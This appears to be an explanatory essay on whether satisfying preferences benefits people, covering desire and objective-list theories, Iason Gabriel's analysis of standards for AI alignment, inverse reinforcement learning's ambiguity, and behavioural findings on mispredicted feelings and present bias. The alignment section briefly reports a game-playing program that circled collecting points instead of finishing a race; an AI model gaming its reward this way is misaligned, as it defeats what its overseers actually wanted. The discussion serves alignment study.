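# Preference satisfaction and well-being: why getting what we prefer can fail to benefit us

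## Preferences, well-being and the claim that one consists in the other

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person. It differs from what is good for other people, from moral goodness, and from things such as money that are good only as a means to something else. "Welfare" and "benefit" refer to the same idea. One view, dominant among economists and prominent among philosophers for much of the past century, is that a life goes well for someone to the extent that they get what they prefer. Critics reply that people often prefer things that do them no good. The disagreement matters in practice whenever one person acts on another's behalf, because the person acting has to know whether finding out what the other wants is enough to know what would help them.

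The philosopher Chris Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), describes someone who badly wants a slice of the cherry pie on the table and does not know that they have recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. If they eat it, they get exactly what they wanted, but they are worse off.

The case disproves the simple claim that people end up better off overall whenever they get what they want. It leaves open the harder question of whether the preference account is true. The eater also wanted to stay well, so a defender of the account can attribute the harm to the pie frustrating that second desire. Judging this defence requires clarity about what a preference is, what it means to satisfy one, and how satisfaction is supposed to relate to benefit.

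### Preferences, desires and satisfaction

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. A commuter who prefers taking the train to driving still has that preference on a day when a strike leaves only the car. A choice may express a preference, but the commuter's choice to drive that day doesn't show whether they prefer driving to taking the train.

Revealed preference is the ranking that an observer infers from what a person chooses. A shopper who buys pears when apples cost the same reveals a preference for pears, provided that she saw the apples and was shopping for herself. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), the economist John Harsanyi describes a case where the inference goes wrong. Ron has pneumonia, and medicine A is the best treatment. He prefers medicine B because he mistakenly believes it is better, though it would do almost nothing for him. An observer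 who concludes that Ron is after B itself is mistaking his false belief about medicine for a taste.

To desire something is to want some state of affairs to hold, without necessarily comparing it with anything else. Someone who desires both tea and coffee, but tea more, prefers tea. Philosophers disagree about what sort of mental state desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account is that a person who desires something is disposed to do whatever they believe likely to bring it about. Rival accounts appeal to a disposition to take pleasure in the thing, or to the thing's seeming good. On all of these views, a desire need not lead to a choice. The entry's example is Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and is not willing to go shopping, so her purchases would not reveal her desire.

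Some desires are basic, meaning that the person wants the thing for its own sake. Others are instrumental, meaning that the person wants it as a means to something else. Heathwood imagines a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has a ski trip coming up. The snow falls, but she has had to cancel the trip, so the snow doesn't seem to benefit her. Most desire theorists conclude that only basic desires count towards well-being. Heathwood is less sure that this restriction is harmless, because a father may want top marks on his son's report card only as a means, yet the marks still seem to be good for the father.

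In this literature, a desire is satisfied when the desired thing comes about, whether or not the person feels anything or ever learns of it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Much later, after Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers. Parfit's desire is satisfied, but he feels nothing. Conversely, a man who wants above all that his friends not deceive him may feel perfectly content while they skilfully deceive him, even though his desire is unsatisfied.

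### What a utility number represents

Economists write preferences as numbers. A utility function u assigns a number to each option in such a way that, for any two options x and y,

u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the person ranks x at least as high as y.

A utility function can represent a person's preferences over any finite set of options, so long as the ranking covers every pair and never runs in a circle. A commuter who ranks the train above the bus and the bus above the car might get the numbers 3, 2 and 1. The numbers 100, 7 and −4 would do equally well, since only their order matters. Harsanyi calls the utility function of modern economics a convenient mathematical representation, and notes that economists could, with some inconvenience, state the whole theory in terms of preferences alone. Saying that an option gave the chooser more utility therefore doesn't explain the choice, because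 the number is higher only because the chooser ranks the option higher.

A second method yields numbers that also reflect strength of preference. It sets the car at 0 and the train at 1, then finds the probability p at which the commuter is indifferent between the bus for certain and a gamble that gives the train with probability p and the car otherwise. The bus then receives p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. A commuter who is indifferent at p = 0.9 thinks the bus almost as good as the train. In an essay that Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Harsanyi takes such numbers to measure how much the alternatives matter to the person. He argues that if someone risks their life escaping a despotic government that has barred them from university, others have good evidence that the education matters a great deal to them.

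Neither sort of number by itself measures benefit. Consider a mother who takes a second job to pay for her child's schooling. Her utility function correctly gives the second job a higher number than an easier life, because she ranks it higher. But she may well have believed that the job would be worse for her and better for the child. An economist who infers her welfare from her utility must also assume that if a person ranks x at least as high as y, then x is at least as good *for that person* as y. With this assumption, u represents welfare as well as preference. The assumption is easy to miss because "utility" long meant happiness.

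### Three families of theory

Whether to accept the premise depends on what well-being is. Parfit divided the answers into three kinds, and his division has become standard.

On mental state theories, only a person's experiences make their life go better or worse. The best known is hedonism, which says that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* tests his view with the offer of an oyster's life, barely sentient and faintly pleasant. If pleasure adds up, a long enough oyster life must be better than eighty fulfilling human years, and many people will not accept this however long the oyster lives. Robert Nozick objected to hedonism by imagining an experience machine, which could give its user the experience of writing a great novel when no novel existed.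 He thought it would be a serious mistake to plug in. A hedonist can answer that people who care about novels for their own sake get more pleasure from writing them, so hedonism itself explains why the intuition against the machine is useful. Some hedonists define pleasure by desire, as whatever experience a person wants to be having. Parfit's example is Freud, who near the end of his life refused painkilling drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria, and who on this definition chose the better mental state.

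Desire theories place well-being in the satisfaction of desires or preferences. They can explain what is missing for the user of the machine, who wanted to write a novel and has not written one. Parfit's stranger is a harder case. If every desire counts, the stranger's recovery made Parfit's own life go better even though he never learned of it, and he rejects the unrestricted theory for that reason. His alternative, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life, but it is hard to settle which desires those are. Parfit gives the example of an exile who can never learn what becomes of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, the Success Theory does not count this as bad for the exile, however much he wanted the child to live. If the children's lives go wrong because he brought them up badly, the theory does count this as bad for him, because he wanted to succeed as a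 parent. Desire theories also differ over whether to count the desires a person actually has, as actualist versions do, or those the person would have if better informed and more rational, as idealised versions do. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, found something like a consensus for idealised versions among the theory's defenders.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's candidates for good things include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty; his bad things include being deceived and losing liberty or dignity. Perfectionists, who hold one version of the theory, add that such goods benefit us because they perfect human nature. The usual objection is that the theory is elitist, since it seems to imply that opera is good for people who neither enjoy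 it nor want it. Some reply with a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit only people who also want or enjoy them. Others add autonomy to the list, or point out that a theory can be true even if it is elitist.

The three families of theory have similar implications for most actual lives, because nearly everyone wants friends and enjoys having them. They differ in what they take to explain what. A desire theorist holds that deception is bad for a person because that person wants not to be deceived, while an objective list theorist holds that the person wants this because deception is bad. The encyclopedia's entry on well-being favours the objective list theorist's order of explanation, as Aristotle did. It argues that people want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing, and do not think it worth doing because it would satisfy a desire. This argument is persuasive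 for novels but much less so for cherry pie, which people seem to like without first judging that it has merit.

### Constituting well-being and being evidence of it

The statement that satisfying preferences benefits people can mean two things. The constitutive claim is that well-being consists in preference satisfaction. Murphy describes it as the view that a person's well-being "is constituted by the obtaining of states of affairs" that the person desires. The evidential claim is that preferences are fallible evidence of what benefits people. A hedonist must reject the constitutive claim but can accept the evidential one, because people tend to know what they enjoy. An economist who takes no side on the nature of well-being can also accept the evidential claim. Daniel Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, argues that welfare economists do better using preference satisfaction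 as their measure than using happiness.

Different things would refute the two claims. The constitutive claim is false if there is even one possible case, real or imaginary, in which a person's basic preference meets every qualification the theory allows and is satisfied, yet the person gains nothing by it. Parfit considers a desire theorist who admits that in some imagined life a person's fully informed preference would be for something bad for them, but replies that real people are not like that. He thinks the reply is inadequate because the theorist has already conceded that the theory is false.

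Invented cases do not refute the evidential claim, that preferences are evidence of what benefits people. Evidence against it would have to show that preferences mislead often, or that they mislead predictably among certain people or in certain kinds of choice. The cherry pie case shows only a single error, and a smoke alarm is still worth having if it sometimes goes off when someone burns the toast. Either claim could also be true without the other. Well-being could consist entirely in satisfied preferences while choices were still bad evidence of it, because people like Ron choose on false beliefs.

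### How economists came to identify welfare with preference

Older writers mostly argued against the desire account. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates' opponent Callicles says that a person should let their desires grow as large as possible and satisfy them all. Thomas Hobbes was friendlier to the account, writing in 1651 that people call whatever they desire "good". The economists who first gave utility a precise role were hedonists. W. S. Jevons, who distinguished total from marginal utility in 1871, used "utility" to mean the balance of pleasure over pain.

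A. C. Pigou, one of the founders of welfare economics, still held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness, and he proposed measuring it in money. According to Heathwood, Pigou saw that money could measure welfare only indirectly, through desire. If a woman will pay £10 for a concert ticket, the price indicates how much she wants to go, and her wanting to go indicates, less reliably, how much she will get out of it. Later welfare economists dropped the last step and came to treat satisfied preferences as the good itself rather than as a sign of some further good.

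Harsanyi, who credits the new preference-based approach to Vilfredo Pareto and above all to John Hicks's work of 1939, gives two reasons for its appeal. It freed economists from an outdated psychology in which people pursue only their own pleasure, and it replaced something known by introspection with something observable in public behaviour. The second reason supports measuring welfare by preferences but has no bearing on what welfare is. The first goes deeper, since people do want things besides pleasant experiences. They want actual success and would not settle for the illusion of it. But this is a finding about what people want, and the premise that getting it makes them better off still needs support.

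Harsanyi supplied that premise with a principle he called preference autonomy, which says that in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." He accepted that people can want what is bad for them, but he thought this could only mean that their preferences at some deeper level conflict with what they are now trying to get. He therefore ranked a person's "true" preferences, which are informed and carefully reasoned, above those that show in behaviour. If we also accept what Sen and Williams call welfarism, the view that welfare is the correct basis for assessing states of affairs, then little about people besides their preferences is relevant to judging a policy. Sen and Williams thought this a remarkably narrow view of what a person is.

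### What makes the view attractive

The desire theory allows different things to be good for different people. A life of solitary study may suit one sister and make the other wretched, and a desire theorist can explain this by their different desires, without a separate list of goods for each. Peter Railton expressed the underlying thought as a condition on any theory of well-being: what is good for a person must have some connection with what they would find compelling or attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that anyone benefits from things that do not appeal to them and never will.

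Another advantage of the theory is that it needs no separate class of facts about value. It explains a person's good in terms of what that person wants or would want, which is a matter of psychology. It can also explain why friendship and knowledge look like objective goods, since almost everyone desires them. Heathwood suggests that, for the rare person who has no interest in friendship, it is at least as plausible that friendship would do them no good as that it would.

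For many supporters, the constitutive claim's strongest attraction is that it gives no outsider final authority over what is good for a person. If a person's own preferences are the ultimate criterion, an official or philosopher who claims to know better must show that the person has overlooked some fact or reasoned badly. But part of this appeal comes from a separate principle about interference. As the encyclopedia's entry on well-being observes, someone may hold a highly elitist theory of the good life while accepting a strict liberal ban on forcing it on anybody. A woman can believe that her neighbour would be better off reading than watching television and still think that she has no business switching the set off. The constitutive claim adds that her belief is false if the neighbour knows the facts, has thought the matter over and still prefers television.

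## Iason Gabriel's argument that satisfying preferences is a weak proxy for benefit

Engineers who build a machine to act on other people's behalf have to give it some standard to act by. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at the AI company DeepMind, argues that people's preferences are a poor choice of standard, though an obvious one. His subject is alignment, which means making an AI system follow a stated standard. He divides it into the technical problem of building a system that reliably follows a standard and the normative problem of choosing which standard it should follow.

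Gabriel argues that somebody must decide whose conduct to include even when systems learn good conduct from human examples, an approach some engineers hoped would avoid the normative problem. Facts about what people do or believe don't settle what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. He therefore compares six possible standards, mostly for the simple case of one person and one machine.

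### From instructions to revealed preferences

The simplest standard is the person's instructions. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, but when this was granted, it was not what he wanted. Similarly, when researchers trained a program to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

The second standard, expressed intentions, also requires the system to understand what the person meant. A system that followed the intention behind an errand would not destroy property on the way. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on this, but he sees two limits. Intentions are usually partial plans, and a machine that works very fast will face choices its owner never thought about. People also form foolish or cruel intentions, and a machine that understood them perfectly would carry them out.

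Revealed preferences could fill the gaps that intentions leave. An AI system would watch what a person does, infer their goals and help achieve them. Gabriel grants that such a system could respond to events as they happen, learn what other people want, avoid doing things that nobody wants, and use data that is available. Welfare economists have also studied the method for decades. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the preference-based approach as dominant in the theory and practice of alignment. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), developers who train models on human preferences still rely on revealed preference theory.

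### What behaviour leaves open

Gabriel's first practical objection is that the same behaviour fits many different preferences. Engineers often represent what a person wants with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, engineers try to infer that function from what the person does. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called "degeneracy". In an extreme example, a function that assigns zero to everything fits any behaviour, because if nothing matters to a person, whatever they do is as good as any alternative.

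Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every number in a reward function does not change which action is best. Observers can reduce the ambiguity by watching people in different circumstances. A driver who always takes the coast road may like the view or may be in a hurry, and if a faster inland road opens, her next trip will help to show which. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirmed that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function. They also showed that, in one standard model of partly random choice, observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments narrows it down.

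That remedy assumes that the person pursues their goals fairly competently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), whom Gabriel cites, drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person using a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, so every pair of p and R for which p(R) = π fits the observations.

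A father loses to his daughter at chess every Sunday. He may want to win and play badly. He may want to lose and be very good at it. He may not care either way and move the pieces out of habit. Or he may want to make exactly the moves he makes, in which case he plays perfectly. The second kind of explanation is available for anyone, because a person with the opposite wants and the opposite way of pursuing them would behave in exactly the same way. If a planner p turns a reward function R into behavior π, we can define an opposite planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R) for every R. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

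Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not help the observer. Describing −p and −R takes hardly more words than describing p and R, and the explanations on which the father doesn't care, or plays perfectly, are probably simpler than the truth, because a real person's biases take a long time to describe. They call these results semi-formal, since the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. But the conclusion is plausible even without the formal argument. The daughter knows that her father is trying to win because she assumes certain things about fathers and games, and she could not have learned all of them by watching him move the pieces. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also doubt that the ambiguity can be removed entirely, except perhaps in very narrow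 domains. They study how far a model of human choice can depart from the truth before it leads to faulty inferences.

The other practical objection is that people reveal preferences only about choices they face. Someone who has never been in a burning building has never shown whether they would go back for a stranger. Gabriel points out that such emergencies may be rare but morally important.

Both objections are about inferring preferences from behaviour. If the father sincerely told us that he wanted to win, we would know his preference, but winning might still not do him any good.

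### Three problems with following preferences

Gabriel accepts that satisfying revealed preferences may be "a very weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy", but he thinks what is good for people can differ systematically from what they choose. He gives three reasons why a machine should not simply follow people's preferences.

People sometimes prefer things that harm them. They may not know the thing is harmful, like the person with the cherry allergy, or they may be addicted to it. They may give so much more weight to the present than to the future that they spend the rent money on a Friday night and regret it on Monday. Some people also want to hurt themselves.

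People also have preferences about how others behave. Gabriel, drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, mentions preferences about other people's sexuality and private lives. A machine that automatically counted these preferences could restrict those people's freedom. Some preferences are malicious, such as wanting to see a rival fail painfully.

Finally, preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people who grew up in comfort. A machine that gave such people only what they asked for would perpetuate the discrimination that led them to ask for so little.

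Gabriel doesn't number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People sometimes prefer things that harm them.
2. People who have lived with deprivation sometimes want less than would be good for them.
3. People who have lived with deprivation sometimes want less than they deserve.
4. People sometimes prefer that others suffer harm or have less freedom.
5. A machine that simply follows revealed preferences will act on preferences of all these kinds.
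6. A satisfactory standard for AI must rule out imprudent and unethical conduct.
7. Therefore, revealed preferences alone are not a satisfactory standard for AI.

Only premises 1 and 2 directly concern the chooser's own good. Premise 4 gives a reason not to satisfy some preferences, but that reason is the effect on other people. Suppose a man wants the couple next door to stop living together, and he gets his way. The couple are worse off, but he may be delighted and may have benefited. Gabriel relies on the same distinction later in the paper, when he says that stealing may be in a person's interest even though they have no right to steal.

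Premise 3 is about justice. An employer owes a monk his wages even if the monk has no use for money, so someone can deserve more than they want without being worse off for lacking it. Gabriel doesn't separate premises 2 and 3. He says adapted preferences are an unreliable guide to what people "really want or deserve", but what people really want may differ from what they deserve.

Gabriel's conclusion is also weaker than the claim that preferences are a weak proxy for benefit. It requires only that people *sometimes* prefer what harms them, since a powerful machine should not help with self-destruction even if few people ask it to. Occasional failures do not make preferences a weak proxy. Gabriel does say, citing a textbook by the political philosopher Will Kymlicka, that the gap between what people prefer and what benefits them can be systematic, but he doesn't estimate how large or how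 common it is. An economist who wants to know whether spending is a usable measure of welfare would need that estimate.

### Why better information does not solve the problem

The fourth standard is what the person would want if they were rational and informed. This is an obvious way to deal with mistakes, since nobody who knew about the allergy would order the pie. Gabriel agrees that informed preferences would avoid many errors and might come closer to what people really want. But the machine would then have to correct people's preferences rather than just observe them, and its designers would have to decide what counts as a correction.

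He thinks the repair does little to rule out harmful ends. "Rational" here means instrumentally rational, or good at choosing means to one's ends. David Hume held that a person could be rational in this sense and know all the facts, yet want anything at all. Someone could therefore know exactly what starvation does to the body, reason faultlessly about it, and still want to starve. Similarly, a torturer may understand his victim's pain very well and still want to inflict it.

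On Hume's view, information and good reasoning do not guarantee that a person's ends are harmless. This leaves open how many harmful preferences would survive in practice. Most people who injure themselves through ignorance would presumably stop if they knew better, and many who do so through addiction already wish they could stop. Relying on informed preferences may therefore remove most of the harm in premise 1, but not all of it. Gabriel wants to know whether designers would still need to limit what the machine may do, and they would because some harm would remain.

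A more demanding conception of rationality would rule out harmful ends directly, by requiring a rational person to also choose ends worth pursuing. Gabriel attributes versions of this view to Kant, Parfit and Sen. On this view, a man who loses his friends and his health by devoting his life to counting blades of grass is irrational, however efficiently he counts. But some philosophers deny that reason can assess ends, and those who think it can disagree about which ends are rational. Gabriel therefore looks for a less controversial standard.

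### Interests, and why Gabriel ends with values

The fifth standard Gabriel considers is a person's interests, or what is best for them "objectively speaking". A machine that followed it would promote goods such as health, security, food, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth. Gabriel models this standard on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's work on capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. On their approach, whether a girl can go to school matters to her welfare in its own right, even if she has stopped hoping to go.

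Having a machine follow people's interests addresses premise 1 directly, because the machine would not help people harm themselves. It should also help with premise 4, since a machine that respected everyone's interests would be less likely to hurt one person to please another. Gabriel does not say so, but it also helps with premise 2, because people need enough to eat whether or not they have learned to expect it.

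An account based on interests mainly leaves out morality. Handing an innocent person to a mob might prevent a riot and serve the interests of nearly everyone in town, but it would still be wrong. Gabriel adds that interests don't determine how a machine should weigh one person's claims against another's, or whether it should count animals and people not yet born. They also exclude anything that matters apart from its effects on people, as the natural environment may.

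His final standard is values, under which the machine does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Designers could then combine the earlier standards, for instance by having a machine follow its owner's instructions unless doing so would harm somebody else. This is roughly John Stuart Mill's principle for when society may interfere with a person's freedom. Because people disagree about morality, Gabriel looks for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than recommending that designers find the true moral theory and program it in. People might accept principles as fair, for instance, because they would choose them without knowing their own place in society. He kept to this general approach in his 2025 talk *A Matter of Principle?*, where he argued that human intentions give AI systems inadequate guidance when many parties are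 involved.

When Gabriel turns to values, he goes beyond the question of what benefits a person. A machine that refuses to help its owner steal may be doing the right thing even though the owner ends up poorer. If there is an alternative to preferences as an account of the owner's own good, it is interests.

### How much people disagree about well-being

Gabriel prefers interests to a demanding conception of rationality because he thinks people disagree less about interests. He says most people accept that human well-being has certain core elements, with some variation across time and place. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), he calls this "a matter of empirical fact". His evidence is that lists of capabilities have some support across cultures.

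This is believable as a claim about what is usually good for people. But the main theories of well-being imply similar things about most lives, so agreement on the list is no evidence that well-being is objective.

The comparison with rationality is also uneven, because Gabriel compares theories of rationality with examples of well-being, and people generally agree more about examples than about theories. Most people would call the grass-counter foolish, whatever they think about the nature of reason. Philosophers are about as divided over theories of well-being as they are over theories of rationality. Gabriel notes that some identify well-being with experience and others with satisfied desire.

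Elsewhere in the paper Gabriel is more suspicious of agreement. He discusses a review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on principles such as fairness but "substantive divergence" over what the principles meant. He asks whether the shared words are placeholders that conceal disagreement, and he quotes Brent Mittelstadt, who includes "human flourishing" among the concepts too vague to guide action. In the interview he warns that an apparent consensus on values for AI may reflect a Western and affluent view. Agreement on "well-being" can be doubted for the same reasons.

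The disagreement matters most when the items on the list conflict. A seventy-year-old woman might know that another winter of mountaineering could kill her and still want to go. Health and security count against the trip, and autonomy counts in favour of it. Gabriel lists all three but does not say how much weight each should have, so people who agree on every item may still disagree about whether the trip would be good for her. Interests were supposed to help a machine assess preferences like hers. The agreement Gabriel describes is enough to guide a machine that distributes food or medicine to people who want them, but it gives much less guidance when a person knowingly prefers something dangerous.

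### From revealed preferences to preference theories

Gabriel directs his three problems at revealed preferences. Later, when he discusses proposals to add up many people's preferences, he writes more broadly that "preferences are an unreliable guide to what people want." Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, also don't limit their claim to revealed preferences when they say that preferences can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. These broader statements would matter a great deal to a desire theorist if the original argument supported them.

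In one respect, Gabriel's argument clearly does not count against the desire theory. If preferences are unreliable because they fail to match what people *want*, then what people want is still the standard. A desire theorist can agree with Gabriel's sentence, because the claim is that preferences are poor evidence of people's desires, and the desire theory is not about evidence.

The causes of harmful choice also bear on the desire theory differently. Ron, the pneumonia patient who asked for the wrong medicine, wanted to recover but was mistaken about how. A smoker who wishes she could stop has a preference that her smoking frustrates, and by Monday morning the man who spent the rent has a preference that his spending has frustrated. In each case, the desire theorist can explain the harm by pointing to another unsatisfied preference. On a theory that counts only basic or informed preferences,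 Ron's choice will do him no good.

Two of Gabriel's cases are harder for the desire theorist. In one, a person wants suffering for its own sake and would still want it if fully informed. In the other, a person's preferences have adapted so completely to deprivation that none is unsatisfied. The desire theorist cannot explain the harm in either case by citing some other, unsatisfied preference, and so must deny the harm or change the theory.

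Gabriel supports the first case with Hume's view that no end is contrary to reason. If Hume is right, such a person is possible, and one possible case would be enough to refute the constitutive claim, provided the person really gains nothing from getting what they want. A committed desire theorist would deny that they gain nothing. Calling the preference "self-harming" assumes a measure of harm that does not depend on what the person prefers. Gabriel's list of interests is such a measure, but he recommends it mainly because people broadly agree about it. People who agree about what is usually good may still disagree about whether it would benefit someone who knows all the facts and wants none of it.

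## How people come to prefer what harms them

Gabriel's premise that people sometimes prefer things that harm them covers preferences with different causes. Someone might eat cherry pie because they do not know they are allergic to it, in which case a warning would have protected them. Another person might spend the rent money on a Friday night despite knowing the day before that the rent was due. The cause of a harmful preference affects what would correct it and how much we can still learn from it about what the person cares about.

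### False beliefs and missing facts

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, imagine a man with severe amnesia who has two toasters. One works normally, but the other gives him a painful electric shock when he takes out his toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters.

They use the case to distinguish two meanings of "utility". Decision utility, which is what economists now usually mean, is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility, which is what Bentham meant, is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is when it happens. The two toasters have the same decision utility for this man but very different experienced utilities. An economist who observed only his choices could not tell that one toaster hurts him.

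The man already dislikes shocks, so a warning label on the left-hand toaster would correct his preference. He and Ron, the pneumonia patient, each lack only a fact. Anyone who knows the missing fact can correct such a preference by mentioning it.

Ignorance explains less of people's harmful behaviour than one might expect. In 1990 the economist W. Kip Viscusi reported a survey in which Americans estimated how many of every hundred smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average answer was 43, and the average among smokers was 37, while scientific estimates at the time were between 5 and 10. Smokers overestimated the risk, which should have put them off smoking. The psychologist Paul Slovic objected that a young smoker can accept a frightening statistic about smokers while expecting to quit long before it applies to them. If he is right, young smokers harm themselves because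 they wrongly expect to quit in time.

### Wrong forecasts of how things will feel

A person may know every fact about an option except how they will feel once they have it. Psychologists call predictions of future feelings affective forecasts. The Happier Lives Institute, a charity that studies happiness, reports in its review *Affective forecasting* (2022) that people are good at predicting whether an event will feel good or bad but overestimate how strongly they will feel. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, call this the impact bias, and they also use the term for overestimating how long feelings will last.

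Researchers asked assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin to imagine getting or not getting tenure, which gives an academic a permanent post. The 33 who replied expected their happiness over the next five years to average 5.90 on a scale from 1 to 7 if they got tenure and 3.42 if they didn't. Among people who had already been through a tenure decision, those who had got tenure in the past five years averaged 5.24 and those who had missed out averaged 4.71. The assistant professors expected a difference of about two and a half points, but the actual difference was about half a point.

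Wilson and Gilbert give two main reasons why people mispredict how an event will make them feel. People who picture one event tend to forget the other things that will occupy them. They also don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of bad news in a way that softens it. For example, an academic who is denied tenure may decide within weeks that the department was a bad place to work.

Exaggerated expectations can produce a harmful preference when people exaggerate only one side of a comparison. A man who expects too much of both Rome and Lisbon may still pick the city he will enjoy more. In the same series of studies, students without a partner predicted quite accurately how happy they would be six months into a relationship. But students who had never been through a break-up expected their happiness two months after one to average 3.89, whereas those who had been through one within the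 past two months averaged 5.42. Someone who overestimates how unhappy a break-up will make her may prefer to stay in a bad relationship, and be worse off for getting what she prefers.

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) studied a case in which people chose badly because they mispredicted how they would feel. They taught photography to 64 Harvard students, each of whom printed two personally meaningful photographs and then had to give one away. Some students could swap the prints over the next few days, while others had to make a final choice. Students who predicted their own reactions expected this to make no difference to how much they liked the print they kept, but those who could still swap liked theirs less. Gilbert and Ebert suggest that people look for merits in what they are stuck with and keep looking for faults in what they can return. When the researchers described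 a similar experiment with art posters to another group, most people wanted to be able to change their minds, even though that option tended to leave people less satisfied.

One weakness of the tenure study is that only seven respondents had been denied tenure in the previous five years. Another is that it compares different people, and those who would have minded failure most may have worked hardest to avoid it. Linda Levine, Heather Lench and colleagues raised a more general objection in 2012. Researchers typically ask people to predict their happiness after a particular event, and later ask how happy they are in general without mentioning the event. People may take the earlier question to be about their feelings towards the event. When Levine's team asked specifically about feelings towards an election result or an exam grade, people predicted the strength of those feelings accurately.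 Wilson and Gilbert replied that the critics had overlooked many studies that contradicted their argument.

If Levine's team is right, some of the professors may have misread a question and had no false expectation that could distort a choice. This objection applies less to the photography study, because the students predicted and later reported the same thing, how much they liked a print. That study is better evidence that bad forecasts can lead people to choose badly, although enjoying a photograph a little less is a small harm.

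### Choosing from memory

People also rely on memory to decide what to do again. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 people put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30, during which the experimenter slowly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The participants then had to choose one trial to repeat, and 69 per cent chose the long one. In a second experiment with 37 new people, 65 per cent chose it.

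If u(t) is how good or bad a person feels at moment t, with pain counting as negative, the total experienced utility of an episode that lasts until time T is

∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt.

An extra half-minute of pain can only lower this total. But people remember such episodes by a different rule. The pain they remember is close to the average of the worst moment and the final moment, and duration hardly matters. Kahneman and colleagues call this peak-end evaluation. For 21 of the participants, the pain clearly fell during the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale that went up to 14. If the worst moment came at 60 seconds, the rule gives a remembered pain of (8.5 + 8.5) / 2 = 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45 for the long one. Seventeen of these 21 chose to repeat the long trial.

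Unlike Ron, who lacked a fact, most of these participants knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use this knowledge when they chose. When researchers described a long and a short trial to other people and asked them to compare the two, almost all picked the short one. A person can therefore have all the relevant information and still form a preference that ignores it.

The experiment shows a bad choice only if people's aim was to feel less pain, which it plainly was here. In other cases the aim is less clear. A climber who sets off again after a freezing night on a mountain may remember the cold accurately but care more about reaching the summit. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by applying experienced utility only where a separate judgement has already established that experience is what matters.

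A distorted memory can even be useful. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman studied 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute, which was uncomfortable but often less painful than what had come before. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the others did. The researchers hoped that kinder memories would make patients more willing to return for another examination.

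### Reversals when the moment comes

The man who spends the rent money need not misjudge or misremember anything. He may know how much he will enjoy Friday and how bad Saturday will be, and still give extra weight to whichever day it is now. Economists call this present bias. The usual model of it, which David Laibson popularised in 1997, gives the value of a plan at time t as

U(t) = u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + …].

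Here u(t) is how good or bad things are at time t. The number δ represents ordinary impatience and reduces an outcome's weight a little more for each day of delay. The number β, which is less than 1 for a present-biased person, further reduces the weight of everything that does not happen now.

Suppose that a night out gives a man 6 units of well-being on Friday and takes away 10 on Saturday, and that β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so he gives everything in the future half weight, however distant it is. On Thursday, both the gain and the loss are in the future, so he values the night out at 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2 and plans to stay at home. On Friday, only the loss is in the future, so he values the night out at 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 and goes, although he has learned nothing new since Thursday.

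Ordinary impatience cannot explain this reversal. If β = 1 and δ = 0.5, the night out is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 on Friday and 0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 0.5 on Thursday. Both values are positive, so this man, who cares little about Saturday, plans on Thursday to go out and does so on Friday.

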